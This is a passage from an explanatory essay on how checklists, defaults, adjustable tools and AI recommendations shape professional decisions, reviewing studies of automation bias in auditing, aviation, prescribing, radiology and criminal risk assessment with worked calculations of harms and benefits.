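Higher risk ratings did not lead auditors to plan better procedures, but they were associated with a greater desire to consult a specialist. So if a checklist lowers the rating, its main practical harm may be that auditors are less likely to consult one.

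One possible explanation is that reassuring answers dilute alarming ones. Suppose an auditor completes a 40-question checklist and finds four alarming answers. The checklist has added 36 reassuring facts to the four worrying ones, and most of the 36 are weak evidence about whether these managers are lying.

Fraud is also unusually hard to cover with a fixed list because the people committing it can prepare for the questions. Managers who know that auditors always count the stock at the main warehouse can hide a shortage at another. An auditor has to work out what these managers would want to conceal and how, and a standard list doesn't require that. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* tested a prompt that does. Auditors who had to link a client's red flags and unusual figures explicitly to its managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. That prompt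 is itself a written aid, so the experiments don't show that auditors are better off without any aid.

### Numbers already in the box

A default is the choice that takes effect if the user changes nothing. For example, electronic prescribing software may fill in the number of tablets before the doctor enters anything. Unlike a list with missing entries, a default leaves every option open, but it can still change a large share of decisions.

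*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomised trial of default quantities for opioid painkillers, covering 21,331 prescriptions at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. Setting the default at 10 tablets raised the proportion of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. The effect is modest, but this measure misses some reductions, such as a doctor prescribing 15 tablets instead of 30. There was no significant change in patients' use of health services, so there was no clear sign that people were coming back because they had run out of pain relief.

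Other defaults have had much larger effects. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review, describes a hospital that wanted more patients to have their platelets counted after a transfusion. Staff ordered the test for 7% of patients before it became the default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the researchers reversed the default, the rate fell to 7.5%. The reversal makes the default's effect convincing, since a rise alone could have come from training or a new head of department.

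Doctors probably hold firmer views about how many opioid tablets to prescribe than about a routine blood count, which may be why the blood count default changed so many more decisions. The review found improvements after all nine default changes it covered, but rated three of the studies as being at serious risk of bias.

Designers can also remove a default and leave the field blank. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026) reports less opioid prescribing in an emergency department after the default quantity was removed. Of the department's roughly 3,800 opioid prescriptions, 2,468 were for a combination of oxycodone and acetaminophen. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because doctors may have been growing more cautious anyway.

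A default biases a doctor's decision when it moves her away from what she would have chosen after thinking about the patient. If she would have prescribed 12 tablets for a sprained ankle, a quantity field pre-filled with 20 pulls her towards prescribing more and one pre-filled with 10 pulls her towards prescribing fewer, though neither number is based on the injury. A default of 10 could still be an improvement if doctors had been prescribing 20 out of habit, but they would again be accepting a number without examining it, and a patient with a broken hip may need more.

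### Tools that users can adjust

Letting users change a tool's settings may not avoid these problems. In *Customization bias in decision support systems*, Solomon (2014) studied customisation using a fantasy baseball game in which a tool recommended decisions to the players. People who believed they had customised the tool's algorithm were more likely to follow its recommendations, accurate or not.

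Solomon attributes this to people using the tool to confirm what they already thought. If a recruiter believes that experience matters most and gives it a high weight, the tool puts the most experienced candidate first. She may then feel that she has independent support for her judgement, when the ranking largely reflects the opinion she expressed in setting the weight.

The result comes from a game with little at stake, and it concerns people's belief that they had shaped the tool. It doesn't show that adjustable tools lead to worse decisions overall. A user who knows something the designers didn't can improve the recommendations by changing the settings, and could then reasonably follow them more closely. The danger is that people seem to follow the recommendations more closely whether or not their changes improved them.

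### When checklists improve decisions

Some checklists do help. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 systematic review, covers four studies of checklists. Two Canadian cardiology studies found that diagnoses were more accurate with a checklist, one when experts used it to verify a diagnosis and the other when it guided a heart examination. A third study, in emergency care, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting further possibilities. The fourth found no difference in accuracy between a symptom checklist and usual care.

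A checklist can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists read written cases and decided whether each person had a mental disorder. Those with checklists were more accurate and diagnosed fewer people who had no disorder. But they were more likely to miss a disorder, and felt more confident in their decisions.

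Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of patients have the disorder. Suppose that without a checklist, therapists correctly judge 80% of patients who have the disorder and 70% of those who don't, and that with a checklist they correctly judge 72% and 88%.

| People who have a disorder | Correct without the checklist | Correct with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 80% |
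| 90% | 79% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% | 72% |

The last row resembles Asare and Wright's experiment, in which the only case was a fraud. In that experiment, a checklist that made auditors slower to suspect anyone would look harmful even if it spared many honest companies an expensive investigation. This seriously limits what their result shows, because most companies are honest. However, Pincus's experiment did include an honest company, and the questionnaire did not help in that case.

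The effect of a list of possible answers depends largely on whether it includes the right one. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on this with 90 advanced medical students and six computer-based patients. One group wrote down every diagnosis they considered as test results came in, and ranked them at the end. Two other groups did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, and the researchers varied whether the list included the correct one. The checklists reduced errors, but not equally across the conditions.

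A hospital should want this comparison before adopting a list, because a trial in which the list always includes the right diagnosis measures only the benefit. If a list raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when it includes the right diagnosis and lowers it by 15 when it doesn't, it helps on average as long as it includes the right diagnosis for more than 60% of patients. Few sensible lists would cover less than that. Patients whose diagnosis isn't on the list would still do worse because of it, and they would mostly be people with rare conditions, whom doctors already find hardest to diagnose.

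It may also matter when people see the list. The experts in the cardiology study already had a diagnosis when they turned to the checklist, so it could add to their ideas without limiting them. Someone who begins with the list is more like the students with the pruned fault tree. A form could have doctors enter their own ideas before it shows the standard list. This would take a minute or two per patient and would also leave a record of the diagnoses missing from the list.

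## Automation bias: how a recommendation reduces the search for other evidence

A doctor given a list of diagnoses still has to choose among them, but a recommendation gives her a single answer, so she can stop looking as soon as she has read it. Early research on automation bias took place in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft.

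### Effort, trust and shared responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias, the simplest being that relying on the tool saves effort. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to check a tool's verdict on a prescription, and the verdict is wrong once in every 50 prescriptions. She would spend 100 minutes checking for each mistake she found. After a few uneventful weeks, she will probably check less and less, because skipping a check usually has no bad result. Users of a very reliable tool therefore get little practice at noticing its errors.

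A second proposed cause is trust. People often believe that a computer can analyse a problem better than they can, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a radiologist answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a tool answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the tool is right on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2), and only the radiologist is right on 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so the tool is right in 69% of their disagreements (18/26). If she has nothing else to go on, she should follow the tool. Her deference becomes a bias when she could look at more evidence and doesn't, or when she looks at it and discounts it because of the tool's answer.

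The third explanation is that people tend to put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, and a user may treat the tool as a colleague who has already done the checking. Adding another person doesn't necessarily help. In flight simulations, crews were no more likely than people flying alone to respond to problems that the automation had missed.

People may follow a tool's wrong advice mainly to save effort, in which case errors should rise when checking takes longer. They may also do so mainly because they trust the tool, and then people who doubt it should follow it less. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes the literature as unclear on which causes are real and when each applies. It also cites experiments in which some people looked at all the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice, which saving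 effort alone can't easily explain.

### A flight simulator with and without an aid

To show that a tool causes errors, an experiment needs people who do the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using eighty student volunteers and a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half relied on their instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

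The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had the computer missed events it did not flag, and they followed its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the response rates of aided volunteers were not close to those of volunteers who used only their instruments.

*Automation*, a NASA report from the same line of research, points out that both groups faced the same events, so the extra omission errors came from having the aid and not from a general tendency to stop paying attention. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly. Commission errors are harder to compare because people without the aid cannot follow its bad advice.

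Professionals make these errors too, not just students with little at stake on a simple simulator. In another simulation, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error against a group without a tool. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees and gave each nine invented patients. For each patient, the student read a short history and entered a list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient.

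The system gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to mention the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. The researchers counted an omission error when a student failed to notice the dangerous medicine and a commission error when a student left out the safe one. Students can leave out a safe medicine even without an alert, so the patients without alerts provide a baseline for commission errors as well as omission errors.

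| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students could have avoided these errors by looking up the medicine in a standard drug reference, which was available from both the prescribing screen and the alert itself. The instructions said that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against the reference. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts still led a student to withhold a safe medicine.

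The results do not fit a simple version of the effort explanation. The simple cases had six pieces of information and three medicines, and the complex ones had seventeen and eight. Students given incorrect alerts missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of the simple cases and 75.0% of the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. Even three medicines may have been enough to make students want to avoid checking.

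In this study, whenever the system missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another. A student who had just dealt with one warning may have assumed that she had found the problem with that list. The false alert could therefore explain some of the rise in missed medicines, and a system that gave no alert might do less harm.

The group without alerts also makes it possible to separate the harm of incorrect alerts from the benefit of correct ones. Students missed the dangerous medicine 69.5 percentage points more often with incorrect alerts than with correct ones. Of this difference, 40.8 points are the benefit and 28.7 points are the harm. Experiments that compare only good and bad advice measure the total difference, and readers can easily mistake all of it for harm.

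### Advice labelled as AI or human

Automation bias may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all of it. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were inaccurate.

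Doctors performed much worse when the advice was inaccurate. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. The label on the advice made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

| Response to the two inaccurate suggestions | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
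| Wrong once | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Correct diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The rows imply that radiologists diagnosed about half of the misleading cases correctly, and the other doctors about 38%. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes would have happened anyway. The researchers included some abnormalities in places doctors are known to overlook.

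The result suggests that trust does not fully explain automation bias. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, yet followed it just as much. The pilots who shut down their engines had also described a more cautious attitude than they showed in the simulator. How much users say they trust a tool may therefore be a poor predictor of how often its errors will mislead them.

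Gaube and colleagues found that advice misled doctors about equally whether it was presented as a computer's or a colleague's. This limits the claim in *Automation* that automation bias is unique to automated settings, because that claim rests on a comparison between people with a computer and people with no adviser. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis acts as an anchor, after which the doctor looks mainly for features that fit it. A colleague's opinion could do that too, but in practice doctors usually ask colleagues for advice after looking at a case themselves, while software can offer it on every case before they have looked.

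### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

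| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group (more than 15 years of experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine) were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. When it was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked its staff only on those cases would see hardly any difference between a trainee and a specialist.

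Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. This could mean recalling healthy women for more tests.

The falls in the table compare results with wrong suggestions to results with right ones. No one read the mammograms unaided, so the 36.8 points include whatever help the correct suggestions gave. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, that would also account for some of the fall. Experience clearly matters in this experiment, but *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* found that the AI's recommendation had a stronger influence than factors related to the person using it, based on 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses about images of wounds.

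### Doctors trained to question language models

Training seems an obvious remedy for automation bias, especially with language models, whose mistakes often sound plausible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and their usual reference sources whenever they wanted.

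Half of the physicians received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the second, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

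These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the fall in the affected cases was about twice as large: 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

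The trial shows that a course of this length didn't prevent the problem. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of faulty suggestions from the loss of good ones.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and nine physicians accept or reject recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven recommendations were wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, and they rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

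Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often not enough to reject them. The study was a small pilot with participants from a paid online panel, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. The result still gives reason to doubt that staff will learn caution from a tool's mistakes, especially on a real ward, where they may not find out that a recommendation was wrong until days later, if at all.

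### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Doctors don't always defer to a tool. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years of experience judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw where the AI had placed the same lesion on that scale and could move their slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, and it judged 19 of the 24 images correctly.

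The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the effect of the advice on their answers.

| AI's advice | Share of all cases | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Effect per 100 cases overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.2% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 2.5 more correct |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 51.0% | 43.9% | 1.5 fewer correct |
| All cases | 100% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 1.0 more correct |

Wrong advice led dermatologists to abandon a correct answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%), while right advice led them to correct a mistake in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Resisting the AI therefore prevented some errors but left far more uncorrected. A dermatologist who copied every suggestion would have been right 79% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than these doctors were.

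This result differs less from the mammography experiment's than it first appears to, because the two studies used different measures. After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists were correct in 70.5% of cases where the advice was right and 43.9% where it was wrong. By Dratsch and colleagues' measure, that is a fall of 26.6 points. But the dermatologists' accuracy on the two sets of cases already differed by 16.3 points before they saw any advice, apparently because the five images with wrong advice happened to be harder. The AI accounted for only the remaining 10 points or so.

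Other differences probably matter too. The dermatologists had to give an answer before seeing the AI's, while the radiologists saw a suggestion from the start. The dermatologists knew that about one suggestion in five would be wrong, but the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Choosing between benign and malignant is also coarser than choosing a BI-RADS category, so a reader has to change their mind more to switch answers. Küper counted slider answers near the middle as incorrect, which could hide some partial changes of mind, but on average participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer.

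Seniority had a limited effect. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but those with five years of experience or less gained no more accuracy from it than their seniors. Trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far people followed the advice, which suggests that it is a real but minor cause.

Physicians can also gain little from a language model that scores higher than they do. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little.

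### From the tool's errors to the user's

Automation bias carries a tool's structural bias into people's decisions. A simple formula estimates how much:

added errors = share of cases where the tool is wrong × rise in human error in those cases

Suppose a mammography tool is wrong in 10% of cases and radiologists respond to it as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 36.8 points when the tool was wrong, so it would add about 3.7 errors per 100 cases (0.10 × 36.8). For inexperienced radiologists, whose accuracy fell by 59.9 points, it would add about 6.0.

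These figures leave out the gains when the tool is right. They also compare accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under correct ones, so they overstate the harm relative to having no tool. Lyell and colleagues found that this harm made up about 41% of the difference between correct and incorrect alerts for missed medicines. If the same were true of the very experienced radiologists, wrong suggestions would lower their unaided accuracy by about 15 points and add 1.5 errors per 100 cases.

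A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs the whole balance. Let *q* be the share of cases where the tool is wrong, *h* the harm of wrong advice and *g* the gain from right advice, both measured against people working alone. The tool reduces errors overall when

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *h*, which is the same as *q* < *g* / (*g* + *h*)

For missed medicines in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, *g* was 40.8 and *h* was 28.7, so even a system that was wrong for 58% of patients would have helped. If a wrongly withheld medicine counts as much as a missed danger, *g* becomes 42.9 and *h* becomes 85.6, and the system would have helped only if it was wrong for less than about 33% of patients.

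An overall balance can hide which patients the errors affect, and that is the main concern with structural bias. Suppose the tool has no field for a trait that one in five patients has, and all of its errors involve those patients. If it is wrong in 10% of all cases, it is wrong in half of theirs. With the same 36.8-point fall, it would add 18.4 errors per 100 patients with the trait and none among the others.

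A second opinion offers less protection if both doctors consult the same tool, because its bias can lead them, or a whole department, to make the same mistake. When the tool's suggestions were right, very experienced radiologists were wrong 17.7% of the time, so two of them working independently would both be wrong in about 3% of cases. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists were wrong 54.5% of the time, and two would both be wrong in about 30% of cases. These estimates assume that the two doctors' errors have no shared cause except the suggestion, so the real rates could be higher.

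### Why simulated error rates limit the calculation

The formula combines the rise in human error measured in an experiment with a share of wrong cases taken from elsewhere. This is safe only if people respond to wrong suggestions the same way however rare they are. In their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of suggestions wrong after the first ten. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, half of the patients with alerts had incorrect ones. The physicians given faulty language-model advice received it in half of their cases. Sánchez considers the error rate in the mammography experiment far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

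The true effect could be larger or smaller. Users who see many errors may become suspicious, so a tool that is wrong in 1 of 100 cases could mislead people more often per error than one that is wrong in 30 of them. A real tool may also make most of its mistakes on cases that doctors find hard, and it would then add fewer errors because many doctors would have got those cases wrong without it. Doctors may also take more care with a real patient than with a test image, or less care at the end of a long shift.

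A tool's value also depends on how often the problem occurs. Every patient in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had a dangerous medicine on the list, which made correct alerts unusually valuable. If only five lists in 100 contained one and the tool caught all five, it would prevent students from missing about two of them, at the rates in the experiment. If it also gave false alerts on four other lists, it would cause students to withhold about 2.3 safe medicines. Missing a dangerous medicine is usually more serious than withholding a safe one, so the tool could still be worth having, but its benefit would outweigh its harm by far less than in the experiment.

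An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes comes closer to the comparison a hospital needs, because the same readers worked with and without AI. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the baseline is unaided reading, this 32-point fall does not include the loss of help that correct AI advice would have given. But the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

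Trials in real screening measure the net effect of AI tools with their actual error rates. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women. The AI therefore helped readers find more cancers than it led them to miss. But there could still be a smaller group of women whose cancers the AI tends not to flag and whose scans readers now check less carefully.

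## How the form and timing of advice change decisions

A hospital worried about automation bias can keep its tool and change what the tool shows, or when. For example, software that calculates a patient's chance of sepsis as 15% can present that result to the doctor in several forms.

| Form | What the doctor sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Start antibiotics" | Accept or reject the action |
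| Flag | "Raised risk of sepsis" | Decide whether the risk calls for action |
| Evidence without a verdict | Findings for and against sepsis and two other diagnoses | Reach a diagnosis and choose an action |
| Critique | Nothing until she enters a plan, then "This plan does not explain the fall in blood pressure" | Make a complete plan, then defend or revise it |

The first three can also appear before or after she forms her own opinion. Experiments that keep a tool's information the same and vary only its form or timing show how much presentation affects decisions.

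### Thirty pilots and three flight planners

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute aircraft around bad weather. The pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. All of them used a program that displayed weather maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots worked with each of three versions:

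- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points one after another.
- In the on-request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both features, and it also proposed a route as soon as the case opened.

The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it would send an aircraft close to the predicted edge of a storm. In the third of the four cases, this produced a bad suggestion. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

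| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | A slower route south of the storm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The risky eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A shorter route on the side towards which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 3, the eastern route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. The computer proposed it because its default settings allowed no turbulence or rain. If a pilot relaxed the settings to allow a little of each, the computer suggested a safer route to the west.

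Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with one in the sketching group. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because if five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, chance would put at least four of them in the automatic group 15% of the time.

The evidence from case 1 is much stronger, and it suggests how the versions influenced the pilots. All 30 went north of the storm. The ten who sketched had to decide at one navigation point whether to stay north or turn towards their destination. They zoomed in on a map to decide, and could see that turning would take them close to the forecast storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on a national map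 and concluded it was fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but the same quick check was dangerous in case 3.

In case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group, so they did not simply accept the computer's bad suggestion. Several considered the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Because these pilots did consider alternatives, telling users to do so might not help much. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this behaviour.

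The researchers also failed to foresee the result of case 1. Before the experiment, they had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not notice that this applied to a case they had written themselves. Designers who review a screen without testing it on users could easily make the same mistake.

### What it costs to make people plan for themselves

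Building a route by hand also had drawbacks. In case 2, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had not opened the wind display. In case 3, one pilot who sketched flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

Sketching did not always keep pilots away from the risky route either. The one sketcher who chose it planned the first part of the flight while looking at the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado. The map of current weather showed none there. He ruled out going west because of the forecast storms, then picked each leg separately without comparing whole routes.

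For a rough estimate of the trade-off, suppose case 2 represents ordinary flights and case 3 represents flights on which the computer's suggestion is bad. Replacing the automatic version with sketching would add 40 slow routes per 100 ordinary flights and prevent 30 risky routes per 100 flights with a bad suggestion. If the suggestion is bad on 1% of flights, the change would add 3,960 slow routes and prevent 30 risky ones in 10,000 flights, or 132 slow routes for each risky one prevented. An airline might accept that if the risky routes often led to accidents, but a pilot can usually change course again as a storm develops. The true ratio could be very different, because each group had only ten pilots.

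*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports experiments with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. A brittle tool tends to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. But the experiments showed that a suggestion early in a person's own work on a problem can change how they assess the situation and compare solutions. They may then be less able to catch the tool's failure.

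As one remedy, Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route in each direction, such as north and south of a storm, and let the pilot choose. Pilots would not have to search for routes but would still have to compare them. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, much as people shown an incomplete fault tree overlook the missing causes.

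### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

A tool can also give less advice by flagging a risk without prescribing an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two ways of presenting the same biased model's output. The model changed people's decisions about emergencies when it prescribed an action, but not when it only flagged a risk.

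One likely reason is that a recommendation combines a prediction with somebody's threshold for acting. Suppose a hospital's tool recommends antibiotics whenever the risk of sepsis is above 10%, and it overstates the risk for one group of patients, reporting a true 8% as 12%. The doctor sees "Start antibiotics" for a patient whose true risk is below the threshold. If she sees "Raised risk of sepsis" instead, she still has to judge how high the risk is and whether it justifies treatment, and she may notice that the patient looks well.

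The flag appears at the same 10%, though, so the model's error still determines which patients she worries about. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues more generally that tools which only describe a situation can favour goals and values the user does not share.

Flags may also have less influence when the model is right. Suppose that replacing recommendations with flags leads staff to ignore 15 more of every 100 correct prompts, but also to resist 25 more of every 100 wrong ones. The change reduces errors only if more than 37.5% of prompts are wrong (15/(15 + 25)). Few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate overall, but a biased model could be wrong that often for one group of patients and rarely wrong for everyone else. Flags could then reduce errors for that group while slightly increasing them for the others, so a hospital would need to measure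 both effects.

### Interface choices in an overdose alert

Militello, Diiulio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias* that an interface can lessen or worsen a model's limitations. They draw on their own work on a clinical tool. According to a summary on the patient-safety site PSNet, they conclude that developers can find errors of interpretation before release and that ways of communicating risk can affect bias unexpectedly. This is a perspective paper with a design example, so it does not measure how much any one design choice matters.

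A single screen can involve many such choices, as an alert for opioid overdose, apparently from the same line of research, shows. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes the alert, which interrupts primary care doctors when they sign an opioid order for a patient whom a model rates at elevated risk. If the patient's record has no order in the past year for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the alert recommends ordering it. It also suggests discussing the risks and improving the patient's pain treatment and mental health care. If the record does have a naloxone order from the past year, the alert defaults to "Do Not Order" and prompts the doctor to check that the patient has the drug.

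The tool can therefore present opposite defaults for two patients with the same predicted risk. Suppose a patient's doctor ordered naloxone ten months ago, but the patient never collected it. She appears protected in her record. A busy doctor who accepts the default will leave her without the drug, though asking her would reveal the problem. The request to check is a sensible safeguard, but it adds a question to every such visit.

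The timing matters too, because the alert appears after the doctor has decided to prescribe the opioid. This lets her make her own judgement first, but it may also make her reluctant to reconsider the prescription, and adding naloxone is easier than starting again. The protocol describes a single-group trial, which cannot show whether an earlier or differently worded alert would work better.

### Criticising the user's plan

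A critiquing tool has the user do the work and comments on it. In *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) evaluated one in blood banking, where staff have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. Their tool criticised the user's reasoning instead of supplying an answer.

The flight-planning results suggest why this might help. A pilot who sketched a route had to look at the weather around each leg, so he had his own reasons for accepting or rejecting the route. Someone who has already worked through a blood sample likewise has her own reasons to consider when the tool flags an error. If she ruled out an antibody because of two clear test results, and the tool flags that step as premature, she can go back to those results. If the tool had named an antibody first, she might never have looked at them.

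A tool that critiques the user's analysis takes more of her time than one that recommends an answer, because she has to do the analysis herself before the tool can check it. She also has to record her intermediate steps, or the tool can criticise only her conclusion. A tool that checks each step can catch a mistake before she builds on it, but it has more chances to interrupt her with a mistaken criticism.

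When a tool shows no warning, it may have checked the plan and found no problem, or it may have no rule that applies to the patient. A user who takes the lack of a warning as approval in the second case could make an omission error. Designers can reduce this risk by displaying which checks the tool has made, such as "Antibodies checked: 12 of 15".

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

A simpler change is to have people record their own judgement before they see the tool's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments on invented criminal cases. The researchers modelled the interface on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. An official sees the rating, then clicks a button to confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi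 only 3.2% of the time. That figure alone does not show bias, because many of the accepted ratings may have been reasonable.

In the first experiment, 150 people recruited from Spain each judged three defendants. For each one, they read seven witness statements that pointed either to innocence or to guilt, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which matched the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

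In each case, participants gave their own rating without the AI's on the screen and, in a separate step, confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Half saw the AI's rating first, and the other half gave their own first.

| Participants who were correct | Advice first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating, in the case with wrong advice | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| After confirming or modifying the wrong advice | 34.2% | 43.2% |
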